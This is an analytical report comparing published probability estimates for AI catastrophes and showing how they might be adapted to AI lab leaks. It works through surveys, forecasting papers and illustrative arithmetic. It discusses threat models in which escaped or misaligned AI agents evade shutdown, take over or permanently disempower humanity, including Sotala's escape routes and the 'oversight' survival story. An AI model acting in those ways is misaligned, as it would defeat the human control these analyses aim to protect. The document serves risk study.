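The closest thing to a published estimate for the tiers is *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, written for the AI Worldview Contest of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and separates catastrophes in which people lose control of an AGI system from all others, such as a war or pandemic that people cause with the help of AI.

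| Outcome | Through loss of control | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any AGI catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| Unrecoverable share | 63% | 36% | 45% |

The last row is calculated from the others, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. On these figures, a catastrophe caused by loss of control is nearly twice as likely to be permanent as other catastrophes.

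#### Where the 26% comes from

The overall total comes from Metaculus, a website where people post probability forecasts. Its users gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to a failure of AI. Multiplying the two gives 17%. Dividing that by 65%, a figure based on Ajeya Cotra's model of when AGI might arrive, gives a 26% chance given AGI by 2070.

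The division is valid only if all of those AI catastrophes happen in a world where AGI has arrived by 2070. Some might come from weaker AI, or from AGI that arrives after 2070, and these should not count. The paper also gives Cotra's figure as *more than* 65%, and dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result. So 26% is an upper bound from these inputs rather than a central estimate.

The authors then compared their 11.7% for unrecoverable catastrophes with Metaculus, whose users gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying 17% by 68% gives about 12%, which is close to 11.7%, but only the 11.7% assumes AGI by 2070. Dividing the 12% by 65% to add that assumption, as the authors did with the total, gives about 18%, so the two estimates differ.

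#### Where the 63% and 36% come from

To divide up the 26%, the authors built a tree from four questions. Is competition to build AI intense or mild? Do AI systems become much more capable quickly or slowly? Does one system dominate, or are there several? Do the systems' goals match what people want? Two answers to each question give 16 branches. For the branch with intense competition, fast progress, several systems and mismatched goals, the calculation is

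60% × 50% × 40% × 80% = 9.6% of all AGI catastrophes.

For each branch, the authors then guessed what share of the catastrophes would involve loss of control and what share of those would be unrecoverable. They put the first share at 70% for this branch. Their highest figure for the second was 80%, and their reasoning implies that it belongs to this branch. If so, unrecoverable losses of control in this branch make up 9.6% × 70% × 80%, or about 5.4%, of all AGI catastrophes. The 16 branches together give 22%, and 22% of 26% is the 5.7% in the table.

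The authors always put the unrecoverable share between 20% and 55% for catastrophes without loss of control. They go no higher because people who still control a system probably have some way to limit the damage, and no lower because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could be devastating even if the AI system obeyed its users.

The shares of 63% and 36% depend on the authors' judgement, not on the 26% from Metaculus, since changing the 26% scales every entry in the table by the same factor. The authors used single numbers rather than ranges, said they lacked the time to test their main claims thoroughly, and recommended that others do so.

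#### Why loss of control is not a leak

Neither share can be used as P(unrecoverable | leak), because both apply only after a catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity, and most leaks will never come near that scale.

The definition of a leak also covers cases from both of the essay's columns. An escaped agent that nobody can stop belongs under loss of control, but a terrorist's use of stolen weights to make a virus belongs in the other column, because the model is doing what its user wants.

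The essay also defines "unrecoverable" differently from the tiers used for grading leaks. It includes any dystopia that has less than a 50% chance of returning to earlier levels within 1,000 years, whereas under the tiers a dystopia that ended after 1,500 years would be a recoverable disaster. However, because the essay starts from mass death, it leaves out a takeover that kills few people but lasts forever.

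An analyst who wants to borrow the shares anyway has to supply the missing step:

P(unrecoverable | leak) = P(catastrophe | leak) × average unrecoverable share.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one dangerous leak in 1,000 leads to the death of a tenth of humanity, and that half of these catastrophes happen through loss of control. The probability that a dangerous leak leads to a loss-of-control catastrophe is then 0.05%, plus whatever the analyst adds for takeovers with few deaths. The 1 in 1,000 figure affects the result far more than the difference between 63% and 36%.

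### Missing routes and hidden links

Many forecasters estimate AI risk by listing the steps that must all happen for a disaster to occur, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Long chains tend to produce small answers, since even ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Whether the small answer is right depends on two things the arithmetic does not show.

#### Other ways to reach disaster

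A chain describes only one route, but Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that several different routes could each lead to disaster. His summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), starts from the most familiar story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. An analyst who estimates only the probability of that story will miss the other routes.

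A system could do enormous damage without being superintelligent, and might need only one dangerous ability, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. A system might also act early, despite a poor chance of success, because it expected a rival system to act first. People could then contain it, but only after it had killed millions. An estimate based only on a chain of events ending in world takeover would give this recoverable disaster a probability of zero.

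If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 minus the product of each route's chance of not doing so. A route with four steps, each 30% likely, has a probability of 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. With six such routes, the total is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)^6, or about 4.8%, so a forecaster who counted only one would underestimate the risk by a factor of about six.

Some of the routes that Sotala describes do not belong in an estimate for leaks, since in them the developer releases the system on purpose, either to make money or because it wrongly trusts that the system is safe.

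#### Steps that fail together

The other problem, which Lipsitch and Inglesby raised against Fouchier, is that several steps can fail together. After an escape, defenders might notice the agent, shut down its machines and remove its copies. If each of these defences fails 10% of the time on average and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of leaks.

But one cause, such as the agent's ability, could weaken all three. Suppose nine leaks in ten involve an ordinary agent, against which each defence fails 2% of the time, and one in ten involves a far more capable agent, against which each fails 82% of the time. Each defence still fails 10% of the time on average. Yet all three now fail in

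0.9 × 0.02^3 + 0.1 × 0.82^3 ≈ 5.5%

of leaks, which is 55 times as often.

A chain of probabilities can account for this if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Once the first defence has failed, the agent is probably one of the capable ones, so the chance that the second also fails is 68%. If the second fails, the chance that the third does too is 82%. Multiplying 10%, 68% and 82% gives the correct 5.5%. When the steps are questions on a form, it is easy to make the mistake of estimating each one as if nothing had gone wrong yet.

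Dependence between steps can also make a chain's estimate too pessimistic. If a leaked agent does visible damage early, people are more likely to notice it in time, so that damage may make the later steps less likely.

### Bates on misleading averages

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates accepted the use of a chain but argued that forecasters mishandle their uncertainty about each step. The essay estimates the risk that an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, given that someone builds AGI. Bates adapted a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as full or marginal experts.

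| Step, given the earlier ones | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97% | 95% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 73% | 76% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 63% | 69% |
| It gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85% | 86% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57% | 76% |
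| This is an existential catastrophe | 87% | 91% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The two groups differ clearly on only one step, whether people could still stop a misbehaving AGI. This is also the step closest to what happens after a leak. Bates suggested that the experts worry more because people who already find AI alarming are more likely to become experts on it.

Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiply the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, whereas multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates concluded that "means are misleading" and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

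Low answers have this effect because high answers can't offset them. If one step has a probability of 10%, the product can't exceed 10%, even if every other step is certain.

#### A small example

Suppose a leak is followed by a chain of only three steps, each with a probability of either 1% or 50%. The analyst considers the two values equally likely for each step, and the three steps are independent of one another. The probability of the whole chain then has four possible values.

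| Steps with a probability of 50% | Chance of this case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.0001% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.005% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 0.25% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 12.5% |

Each step averages 25.5%, so the product averages 0.255^3, or about 1.7%. Yet there is a 50% chance that the true figure is 0.005% or lower. The last row accounts for 94% of the average but covers only one case in eight. The geometric mean is about 0.035%.

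#### Which figure a decision needs

The average, 1.7%, is the right figure for a decision about a single leak. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard costing $10 billion would prevent it. The expected loss without the safeguard is 1.7% of $1 trillion, or about $17 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. An analyst who used 0.005% would put the expected loss at $50 million and reject the safeguard, which would be right in most of the possible cases but a very costly mistake in the one where a catastrophe is most likely.

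The rest of the distribution matters when people can find out more before they decide. In seven of the eight cases, the safeguard costs more than it saves. If research could reveal which case is real, the government could buy the safeguard only when each of the three steps has a probability of 50%. The government's average cost, including the losses it accepts in the other cases, would fall from $10 billion to about $2.2 billion, so the research would be worth nearly $8 billion. This supports Bates's main recommendation to spend more on learning whether the risk is high or low.

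Using the average alone also gives the wrong answer for a series of leaks. Suppose there are 20 leaks and the same three unknown probabilities apply to all of them. Putting the average into the formula for several leaks gives 1 − (1 − 0.017)^20, or about 28%. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each row of the table and then average the results, which gives 13.5%. This is lower because, over 20 leaks, a catastrophe is almost certain in the worst case but remains unlikely in the others, so repeated leaks add less risk than they would if the average applied to each leak independently.

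#### How far the 1.6% can be trusted

The distribution is Bates's real contribution, and the 1.6% is much harder to defend. Drawing the factors independently at random doesn't lower the expected average of their product, so most of the drop from 18.7% comes from the choice of a geometric mean. In the comments on the essay's forum version, a reader asked whether a geometric mean over possible worlds would give fair odds for any kind of bet. Another replied that there are decent arguments for using geometric means to combine several people's forecasts, but mentioned that Ord had disputed them. Averaging over possible worlds is a different task, for which the ordinary average is correct.

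Bates acknowledged that the method fails if the steps depend on one another. It picks the answer for each step separately, so it can combine one respondent's optimism with another's pessimism, even though a person who thinks AI is easy to make safe may also think it is easy to stop. Bates also assumed that only one AGI would matter, but people might contain one dangerous system and fail to contain the next. The answers come from people already interested in the subject, so the method describes the spread of their opinions, which may differ from the spread of possible outcomes.

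### Survival stories

A chain of disasters puts the burden of proof on the person who expects one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the question around and asked how humanity might survive. They described four main ways:

- scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful ("technical plateau");
- humanity bans the research that would make it so ("cultural plateau");
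- extremely powerful systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity ("alignment");
- people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would ("oversight").

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. This estimate is very sensitive to the inputs.

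| Chance of success for each story, in order | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues also considered a person who gives each story a 5–25% chance, and put the resulting risk at roughly 24–81%. The lower end should be 0.75^4, or about 32%.

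They concluded that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity has to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance to get the risk below 5%. They doubted that anyone could justify such confidence, mainly because they were considering thousands of years, over which even very reliable oversight may fail once. For example, a 0.1% risk of failure each year becomes a 63% risk over 1,000 years.

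Oversight has to do much less in a forecast for the next decade, so the 5% does not apply to it. Their idea of survival also doesn't match the tiers. They counted humanity as destroyed if it had shrunk drastically for thousands of years, even if it might eventually recover. Humanity could be under the political control of AI and still count as surviving, if people kept a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Under the tiers, that control would be an unrecoverable catastrophe if it were permanent.

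#### Adapting the method to leaks

The two plateaus come before any leak of an extremely powerful system, so they belong in P(leak). Once such a system has escaped, both have failed, and the 6.25% estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. But most of the dangerous leaks will involve much weaker systems. An estimate for all leaks that meet the five-part definition could use four questions, shown here with invented answers.

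1. Is the system too weak to cause permanent harm? (95%)
2. If not, do the system and whoever holds it have no wish to cause such harm? (80%)
3. If one of them tries, do defenders stop the attempt? (80%)
4. If they don't, can humanity still recover eventually? (50%)

The chance of an existential catastrophe given a leak is then 5% × 20% × 20% × 50%, or 0.1%. The answer to the third question has to cover attacks by the strongest 5% of systems, not by escaped agents in general, so an estimate based on the 2026 incidents would be far too optimistic.

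Omitting a survival story makes the risk look too high, whereas omitting a route from a chain of disaster makes it look too low. Cappelen and colleagues mention some unusual survival stories, such as several hostile AI systems that keep each other in check, and allow for an extra category of "other survival stories". If that category had a 50% chance of success after all the others failed, it would halve every figure in the table. An analyst can use both methods, and a large gap between the answers suggests that at least one list is incomplete.

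Their paper also gives a reason not to treat successive leaks as independent. A recoverable disaster could serve as a warning shot and lead to a ban on more powerful AI, which would make an unrecoverable disaster less likely. They describe an imaginary case in which a safety measure saves a small city in 2030, no ban follows, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident also prevents its harm and may have a negligible effect on the chance of a ban. The effect on a forecast could also go the other way, because a disaster might leave institutions too weak to handle the next leak.

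### Scenarios and underwriters

All these methods need someone to decide which events to consider. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising that work with a scheme borrowed from insurance. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. The aim is to imagine as many of the last group as possible before they happen.

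The method is modelled on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers who cover terrorism. The exercise describes a car bomb that explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and releases radioactive caesium-137, which the wind carries about ten kilometres to the north-east. Nothing like this has happened, but the description is detailed enough for an insurer to estimate its losses on buildings, interrupted business and injured workers.

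For AI, one group would write similarly detailed scenarios. A separate group of underwriters, who judge risks for insurers, would estimate each scenario's probability over a given period and the loss if it happened. They would update their estimates as real events occurred. The organisers would combine the results, publish them and commission the next scenario. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent, which seems wise because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

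The estimate of yearly losses is a sum over all the observed and imagined events:

expected loss = sum of (yearly rate × average loss).

No major AI leak has happened, so an analyst who relied only on observed events would put the expected loss from major leaks at zero. The method therefore includes imagined scenarios. If people who don't use the method would identify only 30% of the imagined risk, they would miss the other 70% of its expected loss.

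#### Limits of the method

Nobody can check the loss from an event that never happened. Carpenter and colleagues include this problem in their mathematics, but they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, making an estimate less precise without pushing it up or down. But the underwriters may all read the same news and share the same fears, and another round of estimates would then repeat the mistake. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident and underestimate the ones they have missed.

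Adding detail to a scenario makes the loss easier to estimate but the scenario less likely. The chance of a bomb on that corner of Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, and the combined probability of a few dozen such scenarios would still be close to zero. Underwriters should therefore estimate the probability of the whole class of events the scenario represents, such as any radioactive bomb in any large American city.

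Money is also a poor measure for the worst tiers, and no insurer could pay a claim for extinction. For leaks, it would be better to ask the underwriters how each scenario might end. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Scenario | Chance per leak | Recoverable | Unrecoverable | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent disables power grids and hospitals | 3% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| A thief uses stolen weights to design a virus | 0.5% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
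| A government uses stolen weights to try to take permanent control of the world | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Total per leak | 3.6% | 3.49% | 0.105% | 0.005% |

In the first three rows, the last three columns show how often the scenario ends in each tier. The bottom row gives the total for each tier after multiplying these figures by the chance of each scenario. The tiers are exclusive, and the totals assume that a leak leads to at most one of the scenarios. The chance of an existential catastrophe per leak is therefore 0.11%.

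The attempted seizure of power is the least likely scenario, but it accounts for nearly half of the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. Raising its chance from 0.1% to 1% would raise the chance of any disaster only from 3.6% to 4.5%, but would make an unrecoverable catastrophe about five times as likely. Underwriters would probably spend most of their time on power cuts and hospitals, for which they have claims data, but the estimate for the middle tier depends much more on a scenario for which they have almost no such data.

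## Comparing published probability estimates

Invented figures can illustrate the arithmetic, but a forecast needs real judgements. Several groups of experts and forecasters have published probability estimates, nearly all of them for harm from AI in general. None of the surveys and forecasting questions compared here covers the probability of an AI lab leak, so an analyst has to check what each number describes before using it.

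### Seven things to check

Two estimates are comparable only if they match, or can be made to match, on seven points:

1. the event, such as a single accident or harm that builds up over several years;
2. the threshold, meaning how many deaths or how much damage it takes to count;
3. the horizon;
4. the condition, meaning anything the forecasters had to assume, such as rapid progress in AI;
5. the cause, since some questions cover any harm involving AI and others only accidents or misuse;
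6. the people who answered, and how they came to take part;
7. the kind of average, which is usually a mean or a median.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. A few very high answers raise the mean but hardly affect the median. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72%, their mean is 20% and their median is 5%. A journalist could truthfully report either as the group's view.

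A threshold set in dollars can also count deaths. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes a question from Manifold, a prediction website, about an AI incident that does $1 billion of direct damage, with each death counting as $10 million. An incident with 60 deaths and $500 million of damage would qualify, because the total is $1.1 billion. The same incident would not meet a threshold of "100 deaths or $1 billion", because it reaches neither figure.

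Horizons are easy to garble. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" above 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary at the top changes it to "this decade", which had little more than four years left to run. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean

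1 − 0.9^(4/10) ≈ 4%

over four years. Hubinger presumably expects the risk to grow as AI improves, in which case his figure for the first four years would be lower still.

### The expert panel of May and June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, which has 339 members from industry, academia and elsewhere. FRI also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

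The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes estimates of the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

FRI also asked when such an event would happen, if it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. It would be easy to misread the last figure as a one-in-four chance of a disaster by 2031. But the 25% applies only if the event happens at all, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that it does:

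62% × 25% = 15.5% for experts

70% × 25% = 17.5% for superforecasters.

The threshold equates 50 deaths with $100 billion in damage, or $2 billion per death, a hundred times the ratio in the Californian and New York laws. The crash of one airliner could qualify if faulty AI caused it, while a cyberattack that did $90 billion of damage and killed nobody would not. Most events that meet the threshold will therefore probably do so through deaths. The forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

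For the worst events, FRI asked experts about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for slow progress by 2030, where AI is just a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress by then, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
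|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

FRI says in its summary that rapid progress makes such a catastrophe about five times as likely, which is true for the two later dates. Forecasters on both sides thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

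Neither row is the panel's overall estimate, since each assumes a particular scenario. To get an overall estimate, an analyst has to weight the scenarios by how likely they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that slow progress is 40% likely, rapid progress 20%, and something in between 40%, and that the in-between case carries a 3% risk by 2050. The overall risk by 2050 is then

40% × 1% + 40% × 3% + 20% × 5% = 2.6%.

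Finding real weights is difficult. An earlier survey asked people to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that FRI was wrong to report the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves. For example, someone might think rapid progress is 30% likely but expect only 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happened. If nobody would choose it if progress was not rapid, that person should answer 24%. FRI corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

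The panel's answers also show why readers need to check which causes an estimate covers. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Experts who attributed a larger share to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. On that view, a nuclear war might count as an AI catastrophe because the armies involved used AI, even if nothing had leaked from a lab.

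### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025 and recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. It covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and for most questions the experts rated only the risks they knew about.

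For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in another area, such as privacy, human rights or democracy. If several kinds of harm were possible, experts were to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the full scale.

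They answered once for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards specific to AI, and once for a world with practical, cost-effective safeguards. The table gives the mean chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks. The first figure for misalignment is calculated from the reported fall of eight percentage points.

| Risk | Business as usual | With safeguards |
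|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" is the category closest to an AI lab leak. It covers systems that can deceive people, attack computers, help make weapons or spread copies of themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or a malfunction. But it also includes cases where no one loses control of the system, such as a customer using a paid service to plan a massacre.

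The 24 estimates can't simply be combined. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is likely, because they never asked for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI would fit the first two rows.

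Press reports made the result sound deadlier than it was. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that "could kill millions", though it gave the full definition further down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage and left out intangible harm. Under the full definition, fraud that cost $100 billion but killed nobody would qualify, and so would a worldwide loss of privacy.

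### The newest AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

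The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

The outcome in this question is close to existential catastrophe, since it combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Unlike FRI's question, this one requires no particular number of deaths and has no deadline. A researcher who expects AI to take control peacefully in 300 years could answer 90% here and still give the catastrophe in FRI's question almost no chance.

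The doubling of the median doesn't mean that the typical researcher became twice as worried, because people favour round numbers and the median can jump from one to another. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. If about 15 to 20 of that 51% had chosen 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. Even so, the change since 2023 may well reflect growing concern.

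Wording can also change the answers considerably. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% mark at 2098. The two questions sound similar, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys with different wording may therefore mean very little.

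Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't help with estimating probabilities because it is a policy preference. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could share it if they considered that risk too high.

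### Why 21.5% can be higher than 15.5%

The FRI panel and the Delphi study appear to contradict each other. The Delphi estimate of 21.5% is six percentage points higher than the FRI panel's, even though the Delphi event should be less likely. Its threshold for deaths is one million rather than 50, its monetary threshold is practically the same, and the estimate covers only one of 24 categories.

| Check | FRI panel | Delphi study |
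|---|---|---|
| Event | One AI-driven event | Harm from dangerous capabilities |
| Threshold | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or comparable harm of another kind |
| Horizon | 2031 | Late 2030 |
| Condition | None | No new safeguards specific to AI |
| Cause | Anything driven by AI | One of 24 risk categories |
| People | Panel of AI experts, May to June 2026 | Specialists in AI risk, September to November 2025 |
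| Average | Product of two medians | Mean |
| Estimate | 15.5% | 21.5% |

The difference in cause makes the puzzle worse, and so does the slightly shorter horizon. The other differences could help to explain it.

#### Intangible harm

A permanent dictatorship that took power without bloodshed would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but might never do so in FRI's. If outcomes of this kind account for six of the 21.5 points (28%), the two estimates agree. Nobody can check this, because the experts divided their points by the severity of the harm, not its type.

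Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at the top level may not be equally bad. They say authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert thinking of lock-in and one thinking of fraud could therefore both have put points on "catastrophic" while imagining very different outcomes.

#### Harm that builds up

FRI asked about a single event, whereas the Delphi experts estimated the harm from a risk over five years. Many crimes could together cause $100 billion in losses even if each caused far less. FRI notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to nearly $105 billion. AI is responsible for only part of this, but the example shows that losses from ordinary crime can add up to the financial threshold.

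Some evidence suggests the Delphi experts could have understood the scale this way. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage in a year. Damage of $100 billion is still much easier to reach than a million deaths, so a good deal of the 21.5% may come from expensive harm that kills few people.

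#### The condition

The 21.5% assumes that nobody adds safeguards, and the experts' estimate falls to 12% if people do. FRI's panel made no such assumption, so its experts could allow for safeguards as they saw fit. If business as usual has a probability of *p* and the world with safeguards is the only alternative, the overall Delphi estimate is

21.5% × *p* + 12% × (1 − *p*).

This equals 15.5% when *p* is about 37%. An expert who thinks business as usual is less likely than that would have an overall estimate below FRI's, and the contradiction would disappear even without the other differences.

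#### Means and medians

The AI Impacts mean of 18.3% is nearly twice the survey's median. If the Delphi answers were equally lopsided, their mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 12%, again below 15.5%. The Delphi answers may have been less lopsided, since the experts saw one another's answers before revising their own.

The 15.5% is itself uncertain, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Consider three imaginary forecasters.

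| Forecaster | Event by 2050 | By 2031, if it happens | Event by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| B | 62% | 10% | 6.2% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 6.2% |

The medians of the first two columns match those in FRI's survey, but the median forecaster gives the event only a 6.2% chance by 2031. If A, B and C had instead answered 25%, 60% and 10% to the second question, the median chance by 2031 would be 22.5%, with the medians of both questions unchanged. The panel's true median could therefore be well below 15.5% or higher than the Delphi figure. FRI could settle this by multiplying each person's two answers and taking the median of the results.

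#### Framing and the people who answered

The Delphi format may have raised the estimates. People dividing 100 points among five boxes may feel they should put something in each, and an even split would put 20 points on catastrophe. Even with safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. This is hard to explain without some effect of the format, though the broad definition of catastrophe must account for part of it.

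The Delphi experts may also have been more worried to begin with. They specialised in AI risks, some had volunteered for the study, and each rated the risks in their own field. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% completed the survey, and people who answer a long survey about AI risk may be more concerned than those who don't.

#### What the gap shows

Different people answered different questions, so the two results don't show that any one person or group holds incoherent beliefs. The definitions and the condition are enough to remove the contradiction, and framing probably added to the difference. The published figures don't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to put both questions to the same people and ask the Delphi experts which part of their estimate involves deaths.

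Until somebody does this, the 21.5% should not be quoted as the chance of a million deaths. The panel's 15.5% is also not an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe as the Delphi study defines it, because the 15.5% leaves out most intangible harm.

### Extinction as a share of catastrophe

An estimate for one tier is a poor guide to the next unless the same people answered both questions, as they did in FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar and FRI, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages from June to October, with reasons both to be accurate and to persuade one another.

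Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, as in the 2026 survey, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives the median estimate of the chance that AI causes each by 2100, and the last column divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure.

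| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

A disaster that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive also kills more than 10% of humanity, so every extinction counts as a catastrophe, and the last column estimates P(extinction | AI catastrophe). This estimate is rough because dividing two medians has the same weakness as multiplying them.

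The experts gave catastrophe nearly six times the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction nearly eight times. But the shares in the last column differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about how likely such a disaster would be to kill everyone.

These numbers are now outdated, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Extinction's share of the catastrophe risk may be less outdated than the probabilities, because faster progress could raise the chances of catastrophe and extinction together. If the two groups' shares still held, the 2026 panel's forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, given rapid progress, would include a 1.8–2.5% chance of extinction. This is a rough check at best, because it applies one group's share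 to another group's forecast.

This share, like those in the 2023 contest essay, can't be used as P(extinction | leak), because it is conditional on a disaster that has already killed a tenth of humanity.

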